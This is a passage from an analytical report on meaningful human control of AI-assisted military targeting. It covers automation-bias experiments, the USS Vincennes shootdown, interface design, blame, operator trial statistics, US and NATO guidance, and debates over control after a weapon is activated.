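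*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice attempts, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser's training was complete, and whether the advice was right.

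People changed their answers 23% of the time, but this understates how often they gave way when the adviser disagreed with them. If the advice was right in half of the rounds and wrong in the other half, it contradicted about half of the first answers, regardless of how accurate those answers were. Few people would abandon an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, so they must have given way in nearly half of the disagreements.

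How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. With other factors held constant, those with the least changed their answers 20% of the time, those with a moderate amount 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn see a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with more AI background also used the advice better. The share of their changes that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose with AI background from about 50% to nearly 70%.

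These differences are modest, and changing an answer is not always a sign of bias. People averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, hardly better than guessing, so it was reasonable for them to listen to an adviser that had supposedly been extensively tested. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for the junior personnel who would do this work. But trained observers would start with better judgement, and people who did well in practice changed their answers less often.

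In two experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), several hundred people saw a rapid series of pictures, decided whether one of them showed enemies or civilians, and chose whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds in about two-thirds of cases, which lowered their accuracy from about 70% to about 50%. However, the participants were untrained, and the simulation harmed nobody.

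Horowitz (2026), writing about nuclear-armed states, suggests that automation bias may become less likely as knowledge and experience of AI grow. The survey only partly supports this. It compared different people at one time rather than following individuals as they learned. If individuals move along the same curve, a short introductory course could take a sceptical recruit to the point where over-reliance is most common.

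An operator needs calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand, so less trust is not automatically better. If the patrol drone's software identifies 95% of lorries correctly at noon and 70% at dusk, an operator who always treats it as 85% reliable trusts it too little at noon and too much at dusk.

### What the crew of the USS Vincennes saw

People cite the Vincennes shootdown both as a case of a misleading display and as a case of a crew misreading a correct one. The official investigation mostly supports the view that the crew misread the display, although the investigators acknowledged in their recommendations that the display was partly misleading.

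On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers had known of a possible threat from the air for less than four minutes, and was concentrating on the boats. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the Aegis system's recordings with what the crew remembered:

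| | What Aegis recorded | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | The aircraft climbed throughout, to about 13,500 feet | It was descending towards the ship |
| Identification signal | Only a code of a type that civilian and military aircraft both use | A military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide corridor, three or four miles from the centre | It had left its route for an attack position |

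The identification error came partly from the interface. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas. The equipment that read identification signals did not follow the selected aircraft automatically, so for almost 90 seconds it kept reading signals from around the airport. A military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the code that the crew attributed to the airliner.

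The altitude error is harder to explain. One crew member repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although the readout on his console would have shown it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was convinced he was watching an attack and unconsciously made the data fit. The investigators also thought he might have read out the distance to the aircraft, which was falling, and that others mistook it for the altitude. The captain's adviser on air threats had a similar readout in front of him but did not look at it.

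So Aegis did not display a false descent, as Puscas's account suggests. But the captain's large screens could not show altitude as it changed. To check it, someone had to look away at a small readout, and the captain left these readouts to operators better trained to read them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, called Aegis's performance excellent but recommended considering an altitude display for the large screens and a way to make the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft.

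The case does not fit automation bias neatly either. The crew trusted Aegis too readily when it displayed a military code, but on altitude they believed a colleague instead. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

The US military was investigating its own ship and had no access to the airliner's flight recorder, and the public version of its report omits some passages. General George Crist of Central Command thought that the last altitude report may have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it settled the decision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had at first repeated the crew's mistake, telling the public that the aircraft had been diving.

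### Explanations and percentages

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents with cars, airliners and air-defence systems, and recommends combining training, design and organisational procedures. The most popular design remedy is to have the software explain its output. The patrol drone's console, for example, could mark the part of the picture that led to the label "military lorry". If the mark lies on a canvas cover that many farm lorries also have, the operator learns that the software could mislabel a farm lorry as military.

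An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance in maze puzzles if they made an answer much easier to check. An operator can check the mark on the canvas cover by looking at the cover, but has no quick way to verify a sentence such as "shape and heat pattern match a military vehicle."

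Percentages have a different weakness. Suppose the console displays "87% probability: military lorry". If the developers calibrated the software on roads where half the lorries were military, 87 out of 100 lorries with this score really were military there. On a road where only one lorry in ten is military, the same evidence gives a probability of about 43%:

- On the first road the odds before looking are 1 to 1, and 87% corresponds to odds of 6.7 to 1. The picture therefore multiplies the odds by 6.7.
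- On the second road the odds start at 1 to 9. Multiplying by 6.7 gives about 0.74 to 1, or 43%.

Even if the figure is correct, the operator cannot decide whether to proceed from it alone, because it covers the type of vehicle but not the people beside it, the value of the target or the harm an attack would cause. The operator also needs to know what would change the answer, for example that the last clear view of the lorry was 40 seconds ago and another pass would take a minute.

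Slides published by NASA propose transparency as a way to keep the benefits of automation while helping people respond better when it fails. Puscas cautions, however, that displays revealing part of an AI's process complicate the interface, which can itself weaken human control.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several such designs on 199 people, including one in which they had to answer first. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked them less. Answering first is not enough, since people in both the aircraft and drone experiments did so and still deferred to the software. But it reveals every disagreement between operator and software, so the console could require a second person's opinion before an attack goes ahead.

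### Immersive displays and moral distance

Immersive displays might help operators notice more. Juan Jesús Roldán and colleagues (2017) compared conventional and virtual-reality interfaces for supervising several robots in a simulated firefighting mission. Virtual reality improved operators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. The study was small, and its operators had to follow robots and fires, not judge whether people were civilians.

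The second hope is that immersion will reduce moral distance, the tendency to feel less responsible for harming people who are far away. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2017) found some evidence for this tendency in an experiment in which people believed they were killing ladybirds with a machine. Participants killed more when they operated the machine remotely than when they were in the same room. Ladybirds are a poor substitute for people, and distance does not always protect those who kill from distress. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) found that about 4% of more than 1,000 US Air Force drone operators reported symptoms consistent with post-traumatic stress disorder, so working through an ordinary screen had evidently not detached all of them from their work.

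A more vivid scene might not improve moral judgement either. A 2021 meta-analysis by Alison Jane Martingano and colleagues found that virtual-reality experiences increased people's feelings for others, but not their ability to understand another person's point of view. The patrol drone's operator needs to work out what the people in the lorry are doing. Stronger feelings might help or hinder this, and would also add to the strain on operators.

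A three-dimensional scene can mislead an operator because the software fills in whatever the camera did not film. If the drone has filmed only the left side of a lorry, the display may draw the right side from a stored model of a military vehicle. An operator who "walks" round the lorry would mistake the software's guess for something the drone had filmed. A designer could leave unfilmed surfaces blank, although the scene would look less realistic.

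Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that better interfaces can solve the problem. She argues that operators are part of the system, not just users of it. The faster and more complex the software, the more the interface has to select and simplify information, and the more it directs what people attend to and how they reason. In her view, this leaves less room for moral judgement, even if a person still presses the button. The experiments support her claim that machines shape decisions, but not the stronger conclusion that control is out of reach. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people kept roughly half of the answers that the adviser contradicted, after only five practice attempts.

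### Giving operators something to do

If passive monitoring dulls attention, operators could regularly do part of the work themselves. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned an automated monitoring task to people for ten minutes in the middle of a session. Once the software took over again, these people noticed more of its failures than those whose task had stayed automated. The patrol drone's operator could similarly identify every tenth vehicle without seeing the software's label. This would exercise the judgement that Casner's pilots had begun to lose, but it would not help an operator who is already too busy.

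Another method comes from airport security, where X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage. This makes threats less rare, and the machines alert screeners immediately when they miss one of these pictures. If one in 50 of the patrol drone's nominations is wrong, adding recorded pictures of farm lorries could raise the share that the operator should refuse to one in ten. But operators might begin to dismiss strange pictures as tests. On a weapon, the software must also keep test cases entirely separate from the controls that release the weapon, so the tests are safer to use on unarmed patrols.

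### Training again when the system changes

J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to manage a simulated life-support system with an automated adviser. Some experienced the adviser's mistakes during training, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen the mistakes later checked its advice more thoroughly, but some still followed a wrong diagnosis. Experiencing failures therefore helps more than being warned about them, and the training has to include the kinds of failure that operators will meet in service.

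Those kinds of failure change with each release. Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update could make an AI adviser more accurate but reduce the combined accuracy of the person and adviser. People had learned when to overrule the old version, but the new one made mistakes in different cases. The candidate version of the patrol drone's software could have the same effect, because it is better with farm lorries but worse with buses.

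Puscas concludes that systems that keep learning require additional training methods to help operators form suitable mental models and expectations. For the patrol drone, a practical rule would be to have operators decide a set of cases that the old and new versions treat differently before they fly the new one. An update that changed only a few cases might need ten minutes of practice. If there were too many cases to learn before the next mission, that would be a good reason to delay the release.

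The Vincennes case suggests that whole crews should practise together, since the captain's adviser accepted a colleague's confident mistake without checking his own readout. In a useful exercise, one person would report a false altitude to test whether anyone checks the readout.

### Who takes the blame

Any of these remedies can fail, and the operator may then be blamed for a failure that he or she could not have prevented. Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish developed the idea from public accounts of accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. These cases show that the pattern exists, but not how common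 it is.

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found something similar in experiments about cars that a person and a computer control together. When both made a mistake, people blamed the human driver more.

The Vincennes case only partly fits the idea. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that senior naval officers had feared for Aegis's reputation, and that the leaked findings blamed the sailors. Crist then issued the air-threat adviser a letter of censure for passing on information he had not verified. But Crowe did not consider the adviser culpable, and the Secretary of Defense ordered the letter withdrawn. The investigation recommended no disciplinary action, and Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

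In a civilian case in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg while its safety driver was looking at a phone. American accident investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause but criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

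Designers can respond by checking that operators will have the information, time, working controls and recent practice they need for each duty when it arises. If the patrol drone's operator must watch for bystanders but the thermal camera has failed, the console should report that the operator cannot perform this duty at night. A commander who continues the patrol then takes responsibility for doing so without that safeguard. The system should also record what was on the screen and what else demanded the operator's attention, because a log containing only "approved" makes the operator look more in control than he or she was.

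Elish's idea could be misused to excuse carelessness. One way to prevent this is to ask whether an attentive, properly trained person in the same position could have avoided the harm. The adviser on the Vincennes had a correct altitude in front of him and perhaps 20 seconds to read it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 did not have the codes for its second identification system and could not have obtained them by paying more attention.

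## Testing whether the interaction gives control

After an accident, investigators can ask whether an attentive, properly trained person could have prevented it. An army can test this before anyone is hurt by introducing known errors in a trial and counting how many the operators stop. It usually has other evidence that is easier to collect, such as interface ratings, staffing rules and approval records, but such evidence does not show that an operator can stop a mistaken attack.

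Puscas defines an interface as usable if people can achieve their objectives with it. A large "approve" button lets an operator clear a queue of nominations very quickly, so it is usable if that is the operator's objective. Usability therefore doesn't show that the operator is exercising judgement, and staffing rules show only that someone was at the console. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the US delegation to the Geneva talks, which said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises little judgement, if any.

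A high approval rate is no better as evidence. An operator who approves 98% of nominations may have refused every wrong nomination, or only one in ten of them, as in the earlier example of approvals that hide mistakes.

### Four measures

Suppose evaluators simulate 1,000 attacks that the patrol drone's operator has approved but can still recall. In 100 of them something is wrong, for example because people climb into the lorry after the approval. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

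| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the operator detect the error? | Errors noticed ÷ errors planted | 90 of 100 |
| Does the operator intervene before the last abort point? | Interventions in time ÷ errors noticed | 81 of 90 |
| Does the intervention change the outcome as intended? | Intended outcomes ÷ interventions in time | 77 of 81 |
| Does the operator avoid harmful interventions? | Correct attacks stopped or made worse ÷ all correct attacks | 45 of 900 |

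The first three results are 90%, 90% and 95%. An error does no harm only if the operator succeeds at all three steps, so the catch rate is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.77. Nearly a quarter of the mistaken attacks went ahead or ended in some other way that the operator did not intend.

Evaluators need the separate figures to know what to fix. Poor detection calls for better displays or training, while late interventions call for reviewing the time budget. The third step can fail even when the operator judges correctly and acts quickly. In Hawley's later account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, an officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but his order led to a missile launch. Evaluators also have to record detection separately from action, because an operator may notice an error and not act on it. The console could let operators mark anything that looks wrong, whether or not they recall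 the drone.

The fourth measure is necessary because an operator who recalls every attack will catch every error, even though they also stop every correct attack. The consequences of a harmful intervention depend on the weapon. The army may only lose an opportunity if an operator spares a military lorry by mistake, but a missile may get through if the operator mistakenly stops an interceptor. An operator can also make a correct attack worse by redirecting it towards a place with more civilians.

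### Comparing the team with each half alone

A catch rate does not reveal whether the operator and machine work better together than apart. To find out, evaluators can give the same kind of cases to the software alone, to operators who see the pictures without the software's labels, and to the two together. Suppose they use 1,000 vehicles, of which 200 are lawful military targets and 800 are civilian. In the joint arrangement, the software nominates vehicles and the operator approves or refuses them:

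| Who decides | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 180 of 200 | 40 of 800 |
| Operator alone | 150 of 200 | 16 of 800 |
| Both together | 170 of 200 | 24 of 800 |

Adding an operator to the software reduces the number of civilian vehicles attacked from 40 to 24. But an army that had previously relied on people alone would attack 50% more civilian vehicles after adding the software, along with 20 more military ones.

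Evaluators can also look only at the 40 civilian vehicles that the software nominated. If operators working alone chose to attack 10 of these and operators using the software approved attacks on 24, the label "military lorry" changed the decision in at least 14 cases. This difference directly measures automation bias. The test requires different operators for the two conditions, or a long enough gap between them that nobody remembers the pictures.

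The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs for military teams of people and AI, acknowledges that such a team can do worse than the people would without the AI. Quandt's review of the report, also titled *Human-AI Teaming*, stresses its related observation that good individual performance does not guarantee good team performance. Separate tests showing that the software is accurate and the operators are skilled therefore cannot certify that the two will perform well together.

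The right comparison depends on what the army would otherwise do. Nobody can intercept a salvo of missiles manually, so the operator-alone condition is of little use for that task. The software-alone condition is still useful, because if the error rate is the same with an operator as without one, the operator adds no protection.

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as a person's ability to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which is based on trust in how the machine performs. Tests of the software alone can support a claim of indirect control, but showing that people exercise direct control requires trials in which they try to exercise it.

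### Tracking and tracing

A team may also get the right result for the wrong reason. If a low battery stops the patrol drone from attacking a lorry full of farm workers, the workers survive, but nobody's concern for them affected the outcome.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven addressed this problem in 2018 with two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners had introduced into the debate about weapons. They adapted a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions:

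- **Tracking** requires the whole system, including its people, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing** requires that its actions lead back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Evaluators could test tracking with pairs of scenes that differ in one respect. The decision should change if the lorry carries soldiers in one scene and farm workers in the other, but not if only the lorry's colour differs. If the operator and drone respond correctly to both scenes in 45 of 50 pairs that vary the passengers, they track that reason 90% of the time.

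This test covers only reasons that someone thought to include. It also doesn't settle whose reasons count when people disagree. For example, a commander may want a road cleared quickly while the operator wants another look at a lorry. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later proposed ordering reasons by how close they are to the system's behaviour, from an operator's immediate intention to a society's general values. Their ordering helps evaluators record whose reasons they are testing, but someone still has to resolve the conflict.

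Evaluators can test part of the tracing condition before a mission by showing an operator or commander 20 new situations and asking what the drone will do in each. The National Academies report lists such prediction tasks among the ways to assess a person's mental model. The moral half of the condition is harder to test, because signing a form doesn't prove that a person understands or accepts their responsibility. An organisation may also appear to satisfy the condition by naming someone who had no power to prevent the harm, which would be another example of the "moral crumple zone".

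Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to bring the two conditions closer to engineering. They proposed four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have, and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software. Applied to the patrol drone, they lead to questions like these:

| Property | Question about the patrol drone |
|---|---|
| People have explicitly defined the conditions in which the system may morally operate, and it stays within them | Does it stop searching when it reaches the edge of a town? |
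| People and machine have appropriate and compatible representations of each other and of the situation | Do the operator and the software both take the approval to cover the same lorry? |
| People have the ability and authority to control the system that their responsibility requires | Can the person who would answer for the attack recall the drone? |
| The machine's actions link explicitly to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | Does the log identify who approved the target, and did that person know they would answer for it? |

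The first property is the easiest to check. Van Diggelen and colleagues call the conditions under which using a weapon is morally acceptable its "moral operational design domain". Their example is Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can fire by itself at incoming missiles. Crews use its autonomous mode in open water, where targets are clearly identifiable and falling debris does less harm. For some weapons the domain may be empty because no use would be morally acceptable, which in practice amounts to a ban.

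The other properties contain words such as "appropriate" and "ability" that evaluators have to translate into numbers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues did not set pass marks, and a universal one would make little sense because an operator may need 20 seconds of warning for a lorry but may have only two for a missile.

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* puts more weight on decisions made before an attack. Its framework includes awareness, predictability, accountability and "weaponeering", which means choosing a suitable weapon and settings for a target. A commander who chose the wrong weapon for a crowded street would still be at fault, even if operators at the console caught nearly all of the system's errors.

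### Attempts to measure meaningful control

Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend that researchers look for failures in the laboratory first, and suggest three measures. Experienced control is how much control people felt they had, as reported in questionnaires and interviews. Moral ability is whether they had enough expertise, time and situation awareness to decide properly. Values evaluation compares the team's actions with its members' values, for example by asking them afterwards whether the team's decisions were ethically appropriate.

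Feelings of control were a poor guide to decision quality in the larger triage experiment. Asking operators afterwards can also mislead, because they may judge a careless approval more kindly if they know the attack went well, and they have a reason to defend their own choices. Moral ability seems the most useful of the three measures for weapons, because evaluators can check what an operator knew and how much time they had against the facts of the simulation.

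Simeon Calvert and colleagues developed a table for scoring tracing in automated cars. Experts rate factors such as how involved a person is in control and how well that person understands the system. This makes assumptions visible and can expose a weakness in a design. But the scores record expert opinion, so a high score does not establish that a real driver would act in time.

The National Academies committee found similar weaknesses across the field. Researchers have devised many competing questionnaires about trust, mental models and explanations, but nobody has established which are reliable and valid. The committee also wanted practical ways to measure how AI biases people's decisions, and better measures of how a team copes when conditions exceed what the AI can handle. One existing measure of this is how long a person takes to recover when they have to take over from automation.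 Counting the errors that operators catch avoids some of these difficulties because evaluators know the right answers in advance, but it measures only part of what the philosophers mean by control.

### What a sound trial looks like

Trials should use the people who will do the job, with the training they will actually have. Developers know too well how the software behaves to stand in for them. The setting matters as much. The National Academies committee describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, where problems with the surroundings and the way clinics worked first became apparent.

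Tests of the patrol drone should therefore have operators answer the radio, write reports and supervise as many drones as they would on a mission. Some shifts should include an error after two hours in which nothing happens. In others, the video should freeze, the link should slow down, or recall orders should fail to arrive while the picture still looks normal. A simulator can calculate the last abort point for every attack and record whether the operator's order would have reached the drone by then.

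The planted errors should resemble those the software makes, including its high-confidence ones. Evaluators can collect these from exercises, but they also need unexpected ones. The committee lists the AI's "blind spots", such as when a Tesla mistook the moon for a traffic light, as a source of uncertainty in a human–AI team, along with the people and the environment. A separate team could look for such cases in the drone's software without telling its designers. The trial should also include correct nominations that look strange. Otherwise, operators will learn to refuse anything odd, and the count of harmful interventions will be too low.

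Errors also have to be about as rare in the trial as they will be in service, since people miss rare things more often. This makes a realistic trial slow. If 2% of nominations are wrong, it takes 2,950 nominations to include 59 errors. Raising the share to 20% would cut this to 295, but operators would be much more alert than on a real patrol. Evaluators could use a high error rate to find which errors confuse people, and a realistic one to measure the catch rate they report.

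Simulators are the only safe place for many of these tests. The committee warns, however, that a test setting without real-world uncertainty lacks something critical. It suggests disaster-management exercises as a possible substitute for military operations. Flying an unarmed drone over a training area would be another substitute. An update that changes what operators see or how the drone behaves calls for a new trial, at least of the affected cases.

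### How many errors the operators must catch

Suppose an army wants to be 95% confident that operators catch at least 95% of errors. The second figure is the standard that operators have to meet, and the first limits how often operators who fall short of it will pass the test by luck.

If operators catch 95% of errors, each independently of the others, the chance that they catch *n* in a row is 0.95 to the power *n*. This is about 5.1% for 58 errors and 4.8% for 59, and it would be lower for operators with a lower catch rate. A run of 59 without a miss is therefore the shortest that supports the claim at the 5% significance level. The shortest run would be 29 for a catch rate of 90% and 299 for 99%.

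The test is hard on good operators as well. People who catch 99% of errors have only a 55% chance of catching 59 in a row. An army can use a longer trial and allow some misses, while keeping the chance that 95% operators pass below 5%:

| Errors planted | Misses allowed | Chance that operators who catch 99% will pass |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

Evaluators must choose one of these plans before starting, because extending the trial from 59 to 93 after a miss would give operators who fell short a second chance to pass.

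All of this assumes that the errors are independent tests, and 59 errors shown to one crew are not. If the crew does not know what farm lorries look like in thermal images, it will miss every error of that kind. A crew that has just caught one mistake will look harder for the next. One crew's result, however good, is also weak evidence of how the crew on the next shift would perform.

Statisticians use a rough correction called the design effect:

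design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of errors each crew faces, and ρ measures how alike the results within a crew are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different crews) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, the design effect for one crew facing 59 errors is 6.8, so the trial provides only as much evidence as about nine independent errors. Catching nine out of nine would support a catch rate of about 72%.

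Testing many crews for a short time is much better. If 24 crews face three errors each, the design effect is 1.2, and the 72 errors give as much information as 60 independent ones. With 2% of nominations wrong and ten nominations an hour, each crew would work for 15 hours, or two long shifts. The number of errors should vary a little between crews, so that they don't relax after the third.

The errors can also depend on each other. If all 72 involve canvas-covered farm lorries, the trial supports a claim about those lorries but gives almost no evidence about buses. An army that wants the same assurance for buses needs enough errors involving buses in the trial.

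If 2% of nominations are wrong and operators catch 95% of those, the drone attacks one wrong target for every 1,000 nominations. Commanders and lawyers have to decide whether that is acceptable, and for which targets, because it is not a statistical question.

### What official guidance requires

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (DoDD 3000.09, 2023) contains some of the most specific public requirements. Interfaces must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. They must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Tests must be realistic and include adversaries who adapt. The directive's definition of "failure" covers faulty human–machine interaction, so evaluators cannot disregard operator confusion.

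Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, three senior officials must verify that its interfaces, training and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate levels of human judgement. This comes close to requiring a joint trial, but the directive doesn't specify a catch rate, a number of crews or a maximum rate of harmful interventions. Scharre noticed that its testing measures no longer have to "ensure" that weapons work as intended and now have to "provide sufficient confidence", which he called a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no finite test can ensure anything, but "sufficient" has little meaning without a numerical threshold.

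The senior review does not apply to some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as missiles and drones. These weapons still need testing, and their operators may have the least time to intervene. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (2023) urged the department to make its reviews transparent and to limit the waivers. Without that transparency, outsiders cannot tell how many crews took part in a "demonstration" or how long it lasted.

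The requirements may change soon. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year.

British and NATO guidance is more general. Under the UK's rules for military AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (2024), teams should test AI throughout its life and consider the people who will work with it. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for appropriate human–machine interaction and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither document sets a general pass mark for operators.

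The National Academies committee went further on testing, though its recommendations are not binding. It wanted user tests before every software update, especially one that changes the display or the system's behaviour, and a record where users could report unexpected behaviour. It thought the Defense Department's usual sequence of developmental tests followed by operational ones was reasonable for software that always responds in the same way, but would not be sustainable for systems with AI. The committee also said that training can never replace proper design and testing. An army that finds a low catch rate should therefore change the interface or the weapon's role before blaming the crews.

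### What armed forces have published

Public results rarely cover more than part of the problem. In 2024, Bloomberg reported figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps showing that its soldiers correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's software, and less than 30% in snow. The figures measure soldiers and software separately, so they don't show how often soldiers corrected the software or how often it misled them.

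The US Air Force came closer to a joint comparison in its 2025 DASH experiments, in which battle managers worked with and without software that proposed courses of action. The Air Force announced that the software took less than ten seconds and produced about 30 times as many options as people alone. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force later said that the options were not necessarily all viable. The number of bad options that people accepted would be a better measure of control than the software's speed or the number of options it produced.

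The Dutch virtual-reality trial examined control only as its eight soldiers experienced it, and the researchers did not count the errors the soldiers caught. The soldiers reported difficulty telling friend from foe, and because they complained about workload, the researchers added a limit on communication to the design. The OFFSET field exercise measured a swarm commander's workload but did not test whether the commander could stop mistaken attacks.

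Armed forces may have better data that they keep secret, and they have good reason to hide from an enemy which errors their operators miss. They could still publish a trial's design, the number of crews and the overall catch rate. The secrecy also covers less sensitive material. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes revised US targeting doctrine that is unclassified but not public. The doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That assurance is about the operator's presence. A move towards monitoring would make trials with rare errors and long quiet periods more important.

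The Pentagon now intends to rely more on results from the field. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter from two leaders of Project Agincourt, an effort to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. They promise that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems expand, but do not specify when operational testing will begin. Exercises could include planted errors and independent crews, but combat cannot. Combat also provides no known correct answers to check decisions against, so an attack on the wrong lorry may be recorded as a success.

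## Whether control must continue after activation

A trial can count caught errors only if an operator can still reach the weapon after activating it. Some lawyers, philosophers and governments think this ability is often unnecessary. Suppose an army builds a second version of the patrol drone that needs no approval and has no radio link, so nobody can recall it. Before take-off, a commander limits it to one type of armoured vehicle, ten kilometres of road and one hour in the air. The dispute is whether the commander controls this drone throughout its flight or only until take-off.

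### Control completed before activation

*Autonomous control is human control*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not speak for the organisation, argues that human control continues after activation. People write a weapon's software, including any instructions for learning from its surroundings. Barring malfunctions, those instructions determine when the weapon attacks and how it responds to changes. The post therefore treats the software as a means of human control rather than a replacement for human decisions. In this view, an army choosing between a manual and an autonomous weapon is choosing between a decision made during the attack and a decision process that someone defined earlier.

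On this view, control is meaningful if it ensures that an operation follows the commander's intent and every legal and ethical constraint, whether or not a person is in or on the loop. An army may use an autonomous weapon only as far as it can show that the weapon will meet those constraints, and some missions would still need a lot of direct human involvement. The post treats other possible reasons to require such involvement, such as the dignity of the people under attack, as separate from control.

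Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, defends a similar view of "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or override after deployment. He argues that some definitions of meaningful human control are "bans in disguise", because they require something that a fully autonomous weapon lacks by definition.

Wood's main example is an office thermostat. Someone sets it to 72°F (about 22°C) and it runs the heating by itself, yet nobody would say that person had lost control of the temperature. Wood then imagines a more advanced thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels and learns from experience. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood concludes that the thermostat was still under control, even if the owner could change it only in the early morning, and that the owner failed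 in a duty to the colleague. He applies the same reasoning to weapons whose users fix the targets and limits in advance, which he calls "will-extending" as opposed to "will-offloading" systems.

Limits set in advance can establish who is responsible for an attack without giving anyone the means to stop it. The thermostat example works because the owner could have remembered the visit. If the colleague instead decides at noon to drop in, the owner is still the person who set the thermostat, but made no mistake that morning and can no longer prevent the harm. The commander of the drone without a link is in the same position if a school bus breaks down beside an armoured vehicle 20 minutes after take-off.

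Wood could reply that the commander has to judge this risk before take-off and keep the drone on the ground if the risk is too high. That is a good answer for a warship on the open sea, where civilians are unlikely to turn up unexpectedly. It also depends on Wood's explicit assumption that armies act in good faith and try to obey the law.

A reader of the 2018 post objected that programmers cannot control what a machine will learn later. Someone replied that developers would have to limit in advance what the machine could learn and verify that part of the software like any other, but did not say whether they must anticipate every change or only guarantee that its behaviour stays within limits. Another reader doubted that a programmer's decision about software amounts to a decision that a particular object is a lawful target. This doubt seems right, since the programmer may never have seen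 the object or the circumstances of the attack.

### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes making advance decisions more carefully through an "advance control directive", which would record what an autonomous system may do when people cannot follow events closely enough to decide. It is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, which records what treatment a person wants if they can no longer decide.

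Devitt considers three such situations. One person may be responsible for many systems at once, as with a swarm. Events may move too fast, as in a cyberattack, or so slowly that nobody can stay attentive, as on a long undersea patrol. Before signing a directive, the responsible people would work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials. A simulator could slow down a fast engagement so they could examine each step, or speed up a patrol so that its few important moments came close together. They would then choose the permitted actions with expert advice and without time pressure. After an incident, investigators could compare the system's actions with the directive.

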